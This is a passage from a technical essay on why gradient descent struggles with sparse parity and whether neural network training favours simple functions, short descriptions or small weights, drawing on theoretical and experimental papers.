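Sparse parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't lower the loss. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ with the "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. Both functions depend on only four of the d input bits.

A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 1 on the parity, and no function of three or fewer of the relevant bits does any better. On the staircase, the same network has an error of 4. Learning z₁ reduces the error to 3, learning z₁z₂ reduces it to 2, and so on. Learning each term also makes the next one easier to find. Once the network has learned z₁, it can detect z₂ through its product with z₁, without having to find several bits at once.

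By their analysis, gradient descent takes around d steps to learn the staircase and around d³ to learn the parity, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is a hundred steps versus a million, ignoring constant factors. The staircase is far easier to learn even though it takes twice as many operations to run. Both functions need three multiplications, and the staircase also needs three additions.

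Abbe and colleagues generalise the idea with a measure called leap complexity. They write the function as a sum of products of input bits and order the products so that the largest number of new bits introduced by any one product is as small as possible. That number is the leap. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the four-bit parity has a leap of 4. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last product introduces z₄ to z₇ together. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1.

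They trained a network with 100 inputs on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The loss fell in four stages separated by long plateaus, and the last stage, a leap of five bits, took longest. They have proved the conjecture only for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, trained one layer at a time on certain functions. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still treats the general lower bound as a conjecture, proved under specific assumptions such as noisy gradient descent on the average over all inputs. The theory also covers only functions with a fixed, small number of relevant inputs.

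### The globality barrier

Leap complexity applies to sums of products over independent inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for transformers on any kind of data, called the globality degree. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with the counts of each token in the input, give some usable information about the answer. If the degree is low, a network can start learning from a few tokens at a time.

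The main example is a graph with 2n vertices that forms either one large cycle or two cycles of n vertices each. The task is to decide whether two marked vertices are connected. Following the edges from one marked vertex answers this in n steps, so execution takes little compute. But any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new graphs. Training time also rose steeply with n for larger models, with 25 and 85 million parameters.

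By contrast, when 24 edges were placed at random among 24 vertices, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it was using shortcuts, such as the number of edges at each marked vertex. These shortcuts partially solve the task, so gradient descent raised accuracy without finding the intended method.

They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved one direction of this for a task variant with either one cycle or three, assuming gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the general claim as still conjectural. The proof extends to transformers that write intermediate tokens before answering, as long as those tokens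 are unsupervised, so extra computing time alone doesn't remove the barrier in that setting.

### Supervised intermediate steps

Supervising the intermediate tokens removes this difficulty. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* for the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. Their training examples contain the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the full parity, so each label is the XOR of two earlier values.

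Labels for the intermediate steps make the search much smaller. With 32 bits, of which 16 are relevant, there are 601,080,390 possible subsets. The tree of partial parities has 15 labels, and for each one the network has to find the right pair of earlier values among at most 1,035 possible pairs, since there are at most 46 earlier values. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can then learn the task in a polynomial number of steps. The network receives the correct earlier values during training and its own predictions in use. They extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the examples include enough of the intermediate results.

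Kim and Suzuki showed that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient step when it receives the correct partial parities. Their network has much of the answer built in, because a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product. Training only has to find which positions to attend to. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that transformers also learned noiseless parities from worked examples that take the bits in varying orders, so the intermediate steps needn't follow one fixed order.

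The solutions this training finds are slow to run. A network that writes out every partial parity of k relevant bits produces k − 1 tokens one after another, while a tree of XOR gates has a depth of log₂ k. Two papers from 2026 prove that training can then move from the slow solution to a fast one. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), training begins with all the partial parities visible. Each later stage blanks out one more level of the tree and trains one more layer to compute it internally. After log₂ k stages, the network gives the answer in a single pass. For 16 relevant bits, four layers replace 15 written steps. The proof relies on a specially designed transformer with a custom attention pattern and weights rounded to whole numbers after every step.

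*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer when the written steps are removed one token at a time. In experiments on tasks such as keeping a running total modulo some number for 15 to 25 steps, wide networks learned to work without the written steps more reliably than deep networks with the same number of parameters. This suggests that the fast solution does not simply carry out the written steps in successive layers. As the researchers removed more tokens, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution.

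Supervision can be less direct. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the network learns the parity of the first few bits, then of one bit more, and so on. Between phases it keeps an unlabelled token of its own. The token comes to represent the parity so far, which leaves only one new bit to combine with it. This worked substantially better than the same sequence of tasks without the tokens. In each of these cases, the final function takes the same amount of computation to run as before, but the network learns it through a series of small problems.

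### Sensitivity

The variance argument doesn't apply to the parity of all N input bits, because that is a single known function with no hidden subset. A suitable recurrent network can learn it. Transformers usually fail to learn it, even though researchers have constructed weights with which a transformer computes it exactly.

Parity is hard for gradient descent to find because of its high sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, and for parity that is all of them. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one of N bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at a position by their standard deviation, can magnify that shift, but only if the standard deviation is very small. Keeping it that small requires precisely balanced weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed that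 the loss is very steep around such weights, so a slight change to them ruins the solution.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, turned this into a theorem about weight-space volume. Let K₀(N) be the number of inputs of length N on which no single flip changes the output. For a transformer with L layers of width D, almost every setting of the weights fails to compute the function on all sufficiently long inputs for which

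K₀(N) < N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5).

"Almost every" means all but a set with zero volume. A network computes the function only if its output clears a fixed margin on every input. With four layers of width 65, for example, the threshold is N³. Kövér and colleagues compare three functions: PARITY; FIRST, which copies the first bit; and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half the bits are 1.

| Function | K₀(N) | Average sensitivity | Random weights on very long inputs | Training at moderate lengths |
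|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0 | N | almost always fail | fails |
| FIRST | 0 | 1 | almost always fail | succeeds |
| MAJORITY | about 2^N | about √N | theorem doesn't apply | succeeds |

A function can have zero volume under the theorem and still be easy to learn in practice. FIRST has zero volume, as PARITY does, yet it needs no gates and transformers learn it reliably. The theorem concerns a single setting of the weights that works at every length, and failures may only be guaranteed at lengths longer than any input in use. For a fixed length, the volume can be greater than zero. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Practical transformers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and Kövér and colleagues prove that with this addition no transformer can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long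 inputs. That rules out MAJORITY as well, so the contrast between MAJORITY and PARITY depends on leaving the added constant out.

The argument from random weights to trained ones is only partly proved. Bayesian updating starts with a probability for each setting of the weights and adjusts it according to the data, so a region with zero volume would keep zero probability. Gradient descent moves the weights instead, so it could in principle end up in such a region. Kövér and colleagues cite theorems that connect volume to how well trained networks generalise, and they found that trained transformers kept the preference for low sensitivity.

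Better training targets can overcome this preference, at least at practical lengths. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on parity with different targets. Those trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs. Those trained to write out intermediate steps were always right on inputs of up to 256 bits. Others were trained to give the running parity at every position without writing anything first, and 15 of 18 runs solved the task. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that compute parity in a single pass, but in these experiments it did not find them when trained on the final answer alone.

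### Hard for gradient descent or for every algorithm

The parities that gradient descent fails to find are easy to find by elimination, the method schoolchildren use to solve simultaneous equations. If bits are again written as 0 and 1, and vᵢ is 1 when bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise, then the label is the remainder of v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d after division by 2. Every example is therefore a linear equation in the unknown v's. For example, with three bits, the inputs 110, 011 and 111 might have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The first equation, v₁ + v₂ = 1, and the third, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, together give v₃ = 1 modulo 2. The second, v₂ + v₃ = 1, then gives v₂ = 0, so v₁ = 1 and the hidden subset consists of the first and third bits.

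This method, Gaussian elimination, needs slightly more than d examples and around d³ operations. For 30 bits, that is about 27,000 operations, which take a computer well under a second. It works because it combines individual examples with each other, whereas an averaged gradient blends them all. Barzilai and Shamir note that some networks can carry out Gaussian elimination while SGD trains them, but only with an extremely unnatural architecture that makes training imitate a general-purpose computer. The practical lower bounds therefore apply to ordinary networks, or to gradients that the learner receives only with limited precision.

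Elimination fails when even a few labels are randomly wrong, because adding equations together compounds the errors. The best-known general method for noisy parity, the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm, is faster than exponential but far from polynomial. For sparse noisy parity, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n to a power proportional to k. If no faster algorithm exists, then gradient descent, which takes around n^k steps, is already close to the best possible method for noisy labels, and its difficulty with sparse parity has little to do with its use of gradients.

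The gradient-variance bound, the statistical query bound and the theorem of Kövér and colleagues do not depend on unproven assumptions, but their scope is limited. The first two each cover only a restricted kind of learner, and the third covers only random weights. Noisy parity is conjectured to be hard for every algorithm, and this conjecture is well tested because several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

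Cryptography also supports the broadest negative result. Wies and colleagues state that some functions are quick to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from inputs and outputs alone. The standard argument uses pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A learner that could predict such a function from examples would break the cryptography. If the cryptography is secure, no efficient training method can learn these functions unless the training data include intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues also base the result on a second assumption, from Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016), about how hard it is to prove that random logical formulas have no solution.

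None of these results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Ilango's 2020 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest circuit for a function with only some of its outputs specified did depend on the hypothesis, so it no longer establishes that result. The later proof that the problem is NP-complete doesn't need the hypothesis. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but not polynomial, so they don't contradict Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's assumption, which concerns polynomial time.

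## Does training favour functions with short descriptions?

A hidden parity has a very short description, yet gradient descent often fails to find it, so training does not always favour short descriptions. It may still usually favour them, but the main evidence for this comes from untrained networks.

### Random networks and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew 100 million random settings of the weights in a fully connected network with ten layers of 40 units, and recorded which function of seven bits each setting computed. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, simple functions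 came up far more often than complex ones.

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Mingard and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. It reads a string from left to right and counts the new patterns it meets. A string that keeps repeating 01 scores low, and a string of coin flips scores high. The probability P(f) that random weights compute a function f of complexity K(f) roughly obeys

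P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the upper limit.

The inequality implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. Parity has a short program but may still be rare, because it is a sensitive function and those are rare in random transformers.

The complexity of the function a random network computes also depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity K. That number grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind. With a slightly weaker bias, random networks would mostly compute complex functions. For example, if the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), each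 function at complexity 100 would be 2^72 times less likely than one at complexity 20, but there are 2^80 times as many of them, so a random network would be 256 times more likely to land at 100 than at 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias matters for learning by varying its strength in networks of tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1. Larger random weights push such a network into a chaotic regime, where two nearly identical inputs grow further apart from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. (With ReLU units, the size of the weights hardly affects the bias.) The researchers compared weights with a standard deviation of 1 and of 8. They estimate that even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but that was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity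 increases.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. On simple targets, the version with small weights made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic version usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

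Larger starting weights could also harm generalisation in some other way, such as by changing how training proceeds. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the result of training without using trained networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the functions closest to the target would fit the training set. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.95^64, or about 4%, chance of fitting 64 random examples. For a function that is wrong on 25% of inputs, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' complexity, for both versions and for several targets and training set sizes.

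The same pattern appeared with images. Fully connected networks with 200 units per layer were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs until they classified every training image correctly. Larger starting weights and more layers, which both push the network towards chaos, led to more errors on new images. Randomising a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the simplicity-biased networks. These networks were too large for the researchers to repeat their prediction, so the image results support the explanation less directly.

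The seven-bit experiment can't show whether training favours functions with short descriptions or functions that take little computation. Any function of seven bits needs at most a few hundred logic gates, so no function in the experiment has a short program but a long running time. Functions with low Lempel-Ziv scores probably tend to have small circuits too.

One proposed explanation of the bias concerns circuit size rather than description length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space. Intuitively, if a function needs only a few units, the rest can take many different settings without changing the output. A narrow network resembles a small Boolean circuit, so this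 proof gives no reason to expect random weights to favour a short program that loops many times and needs a large circuit.

### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

If random weights already favour simple functions, gradient descent may find such functions without any bias of its own. This can be tested by comparing gradient descent with a learner that draws random weights until they fit all the training examples. The chance that this learner ends up with a particular function depends only on the volume of weight space that produces that function.

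Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison across many datasets and architectures in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They found that, to a first approximation, stochastic gradient descent reached a given function as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues found the same for the seven-bit functions. With squared error as the loss, they could calculate the sampling probabilities exactly for an infinitely wide network, and these were close to the probabilities under gradient descent on their much smaller network.

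In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a guess-and-check method that draws random weights until a setting gets every training example right, without computing gradients. On training sets small enough for this to be feasible, its accuracy on new examples was comparable to that of gradient descent. They concluded that the bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

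Peleg and Hein (2024) then separated the effects of the optimizer and the architecture, again with few training examples. Wider networks generalised better under gradient descent, but randomly sampled networks did not benefit from width in the same way, so Peleg and Hein attributed the gain to the optimizer. Deeper networks generalised worse in both cases, which they attributed to the architecture.

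These direct comparisons use small tasks because sampling quickly becomes infeasible as the number of training examples grows. Mingard and colleagues use a bound under which the chance that random weights fit m training examples is at most about e^(−mε), where ε is the error rate on new examples. For 1,000 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is e^(−100), so the sampler would need at least 10^43 draws. Gradient descent fits 1,000 examples in minutes, so it must search differently, even if it often arrives at similar functions.

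Small tasks may also hide what gradient descent contributes. With a few dozen examples, a network has little chance to learn useful intermediate features, and calculations for infinitely wide networks leave out much of that learning. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. They also write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds. They offer the volume argument to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one network generalises better than another.

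Larger experiments of this kind would also not show how a network computes its function, because P(f) adds up all the weight settings that compute f, whatever method they use. Even if gradient descent sampled functions exactly in proportion to their volume, we would not know whether a network that adds numbers uses a short circuit or a long one. Mingard and colleagues also recorded each function when training error first reached zero, so their results do not cover later changes.

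### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the volume around individual solutions. It concerns Bayesian updating rather than gradient descent. A Bayesian learner ends up favouring regions of weight space with low free energy, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the region as a whole gives to the data. For n examples, the free energy of a region is approximately

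nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. Apart from logarithmic factors, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is proportional to ε^λ.

For example, suppose a network with one weight has an excess loss of w². The excess loss stays under 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, which is ten times the volume. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With 10,000 examples, the free energies differ by a quarter of log 10,000, which makes the second solution about ten times as probable as the first.

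In classical statistical models, where every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, λ is half the number of parameters, which matches the intuition that models with fewer parameters are simpler. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. Neural networks contain many weights that matter only weakly or only in combination with others, so λ can be far below half the number of weights. Unlike the length of a program, λ also depends on the distribution of the data.

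The formula implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example than another's, but its learning coefficient is 10 higher. After n examples, its advantage from the lower loss is 0.01n and its disadvantage from the higher coefficient is 10 log n, so it becomes the preferred solution only after about 9,100 examples.

An argument about Turing machines shows that a low learning coefficient does not always mean a short description. A universal machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape, symbol by symbol. In the argument, each symbol has a small chance of being misread every time the machine reads it. These chances are continuous, so they can act as weights, and a program without errors is the point where they are all zero. The learning coefficient at that point depends on how quickly the output deteriorates as the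 chances increase.

If a single misreading of a symbol can change the output, the loss grows with the square of the chance of error. The symbol then contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as a parameter does in a classical model. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of the symbol, the loss is flatter near zero and the symbol contributes at most 1/(s + 2). A symbol protected against one misreading therefore contributes at most 1/3.

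A program can get this protection by running its main calculation three times and taking a majority vote. Suppose the original has 300 unprotected bits, and the code for the repetition and the vote adds 40. If the contributions of separate bits add up, the original has a learning coefficient of 150. The longer program has a coefficient of at most 120, with at most 100 from the protected bits and 20 from the new ones. The Bayesian learner favours the longer program even though it has 40 more bits and takes more than three times as long to run.

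This is a toy model, and nobody knows whether the training of neural networks favours error correction in this way. One possible example is the "backup heads" in transformers, which are attention heads that take over when another head is removed. The relation between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is not well understood either. But the argument refutes the common assumption that a Bayesian preference for simplicity must be a preference for short programs. In this example, the bias also favours programs that take more computation to run.

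The learning coefficient may still track a practical kind of description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) extended the theory of description length to models of this kind and tested it on the Pythia family of language models. Estimates of the learning coefficient correlated closely with how far the weights could be compressed, for example by storing each one with fewer bits. This kind of compression measures how precisely the weights must be specified, not the length of the shortest program for the function.

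### Training for a short description

The biases discussed so far arise without an explicit term in the loss. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) added description length to the loss for transformers and tested whether gradient descent could reduce it.

They start from a two-part code. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

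−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

where α(h) is the prior probability of the weights h, and p(Y | X, h) is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels Y for the inputs X. The second term is the usual training loss, and the first charges for the model. The prior determines which weights count as simple, and a poorly chosen one might make some regularities expensive to describe even though a short program could capture them.

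Shaw and colleagues proved that transformers have priors that avoid this problem. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter for a universal machine, and trainable tokens in front of the input hold the program. Describing the interpreter takes a fixed number of bits, so a program of length |z| takes |z| bits plus a constant. The number of layers limits the running time, and the number of extra tokens limits the memory. As both limits grow, the minimum total description length approaches the one given by Kolmogorov complexity, to within a constant.

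In a version of this code that stores trained weights at limited precision, the description stays short because all layers share the same weights. Without sharing, the bound on description length also grows with the number of layers. Ordinary transformers do not share weights across layers, so they may need a long description, as well as a lot of computation, to implement a function that a short loop can compute.

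For training, Shaw and colleagues used a prior that gives weights short descriptions if they cluster around a few values. They also trained a range for each weight instead of an exact value, so that weights needing little precision take few bits to describe. The resulting objective is differentiable, so gradient descent can optimise it directly, and they proved that it keeps the theoretical guarantee.

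The experiment tested whether the network had learned the general rule for parity, using sequences unlike those in training, mainly longer ones. For comparison, it also used a different starting point, a solution built by hand with ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy outside the training range |
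|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | labels only | not given | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The solution that generalised had by far the shorter description, so it scored better on the objective. But standard optimizers starting from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long. Both networks got every training example right, so the optimizers could fit the labels. They did not find the short way of fitting them, even though the objective explicitly rewarded short descriptions.

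Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler case, a two-layer network that had to learn an identity function. Random starting weights again led to a much worse value of the objective than weights set by hand. The hand-set weights formed several tight clusters, but during training the prior collapsed into a single broad one. Another optimizer or another prior might avoid this collapse. Parity is also particularly hard for gradient descent to learn, so the gap may be smaller for other functions. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that training will find the shortest solution just because the objective favours it.

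### Compression and the choice of features

Another line of work uses description length to predict what ordinary training does. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to shortcuts, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. They assume that a network behaves as if it were minimising the total length of a two-part code. The first part describes a rule and has a fixed length for that rule, while the second grows with every example the rule predicts imperfectly.

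Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total description until the training set reaches 4,750 examples, after which the shape rule does. So the theory predicts both which features a network will use and how many examples it will take for the network to switch.

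Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as small or large. Each image had three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark of pixels along the right edge. In one set of experiments, colour was a simple but less reliable clue, and networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the other, the watermark predicted the label better than shape did, but using it required memorising many patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched at larger ones to the watermark, which would fail on images from a new source.

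Across the different settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, the networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched to the watermark later when there were more watermark patterns. However, they switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory considers only rules that use one kind of clue, while a real network can combine different kinds.

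We can learn less about Kolmogorov complexity from this result than it first appears, because Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule with prequential coding. This method trains a network on part of the data, uses it to encode the next part, and then retrains it with that part included. The length of a rule is the number of extra bits needed before the network has learned it, so a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how easily networks learn each clue on its own predicts which clue they will use when several are available. This finding is useful, but it concerns learnability, and a hidden parity would have a very long description by the same measure.

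Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connected this code to the trained weights more precisely. Their sender and receiver share the architecture, starting weights and optimizer, so after decoding the labels, the receiver can repeat the training and obtain the same network without being sent any weights. The regret is the length of the prequential code minus the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. Yang and colleagues proved that, when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, the regret had a correlation of over 0.9 with the error on new images.

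The bound applies to a code based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. In this code, weights have short descriptions if training is likely to reach them. A hand-built solution that training almost never finds would have a long description, even if a short program could generate it. High correlations with regret are therefore good evidence that this quantity predicts generalisation, but they don't show that gradient descent favours programs that are short by a measure independent of training.

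### The program-synthesis hypothesis

Many researchers at AI companies and in interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs) hold a stronger claim, that deep learning searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a computation built from small pieces that each use only a few inputs, as logic gates do. Under this hypothesis, Solomonoff's theory of prediction describes the ideal, and gradient descent achieves something similar with a manageable amount of computation.

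Much of the direct evidence comes from networks whose internal units researchers have examined. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, they traced a unit that responds to cars back to units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn depend on detectors for simpler shapes. The network uses many of these simpler detectors for several kinds of object. The hypothesis would also explain why the same architecture can learn a general rule from real labels and memorise random ones, since only the real labels have a short explanation that training can find.

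Even proponents of this idea acknowledge two gaps in it. The first is that programs are discrete and weights are continuous. One can smoothly change weights that carry out one program into weights that carry out another, with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. So it is unclear what it means for a setting of the weights to contain a particular program, let alone one of a certain length.

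The other gap is how gradient descent would find short programs. The loss depends on the network's outputs and contains no term for program length, so something else would have to make gradient descent favour short programs. Weight decay is one candidate, since some theorems link weight norm to Kolmogorov complexity. The speed of the search is also unexplained, because the known approximations to Solomonoff's method, like Levin's search, take exponential time.

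One suggested answer is that the architecture connects programs by paths along which the loss keeps falling. If simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones that share their parts, gradient descent could build a program step by step instead of searching through all of them. Nobody has worked this out in detail, but it agrees well with what Abbe and colleagues found for staircase functions and parities. In this version of the hypothesis, however, a program's learnability depends on the series of useful steps leading to it, and a longer program can have a better series than a shorter one.

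### Which simplicity?

Some researchers who measure these biases connect them to Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more probability to data that short programs can generate. Mingard and colleagues call the link an interesting direction to explore. Sterkenburg discusses their work and doubts that the link can explain why networks generalise.

Sterkenburg's objection starts from the fact that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which less likely outcomes get longer descriptions. An outcome with a probability of 1/8, for instance, gets a description of three bits. Every learner that makes probabilistic predictions therefore favours outcomes that are simple under some code. Finding that a network's bias matches Lempel-Ziv compression identifies the code that suits that network, which he considers interesting and possibly significant, but it does not show that the network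 approximates a uniquely correct standard of simplicity.

Solomonoff's theory doesn't provide such a standard either. Its prior, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of universal machine, and for any particular string the difference between machines can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and resource limits.

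Solomonoff's predictor converges on the right answer for every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence on which it fails by working out its prediction at each step and then choosing a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2. A neural network is computable, so it cannot have this guarantee, however closely it resembles Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg advises asking which kinds of data suit the particular bias of neural networks and which do not.

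Ebtekar and colleagues defend the universal theory. They imagine learning a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, after seeing that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Experience with earlier problems can't justify the guess, because generalising from earlier problems to a new one is a learning problem of the same kind. So some bias has to come from outside the data.

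They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner can already access, including existing software and programming languages. This makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, since a learner with access to a better language can invoke it with a short command. They prove that another predictor can beat this one by more than a constant only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

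The theorem sets a standard for prediction with unlimited computing time, and Ebtekar and colleagues deliberately leave aside the trade-off between time and data. They agree with Sterkenburg that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. They cite the bias of random weights in neural networks as one of several indications that modern systems roughly approximate universal induction, but they say it is not yet known whether that bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for the optimizers used in practice.

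## Does training favour small weights, and what do small weights measure?

Training favours small weights in two ways. Most people who train networks add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Even without it, gradient descent tends towards weights that are small relative to the margin by which the network separates the training examples. Several theorems tie the smallest possible weight norm to either the network's running time or the number of bits needed to describe it, depending on the architecture, although weight size has no obvious connection with either.

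### Two sources of pressure

With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss L(w), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight that doesn't affect the loss halves about every 6,900 steps. A weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps restoring it. This also matters when a memorising and a generalising solution compete inside one network.

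The other pressure comes from gradient descent itself. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied classifiers in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's weighted sum) have this property.

Suppose a two-layer network of this kind classifies every training example correctly, and its output on the hardest example is 1 in the right direction. Doubling all the weights raises that output to 4. If the loss on an example is e^(−output), it falls from 0.37 to 0.02, although the network's decisions don't change. Larger weights can always lower the loss further, and Lyu and Li proved that the norm of the weights grows without limit during training.

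The weights become small relative to the margin, which is the output on the hardest training example. Lyu and Li divided the margin by ‖w‖^L and proved that, once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this ratio never decreases. Maximising the ratio is equivalent to finding the smallest ‖w‖ for which the margin is at least 1.

This drift is slow. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate, and the ratio reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the ratio reached about 0.0012.

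Gradient descent may also not find the solution with the smallest norm. The theorem guarantees only that the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases, including two-layer ReLU networks, such a point need not be a local optimum. The theorem also excludes residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), described the bias of gradient descent in such networks as not well understood.

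### From small weights to few paths

Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, and the task requires w₁w₂ = 4. The pair (4, 1) has a squared norm of 17 and the pair (2, 2) has one of 8. In general,

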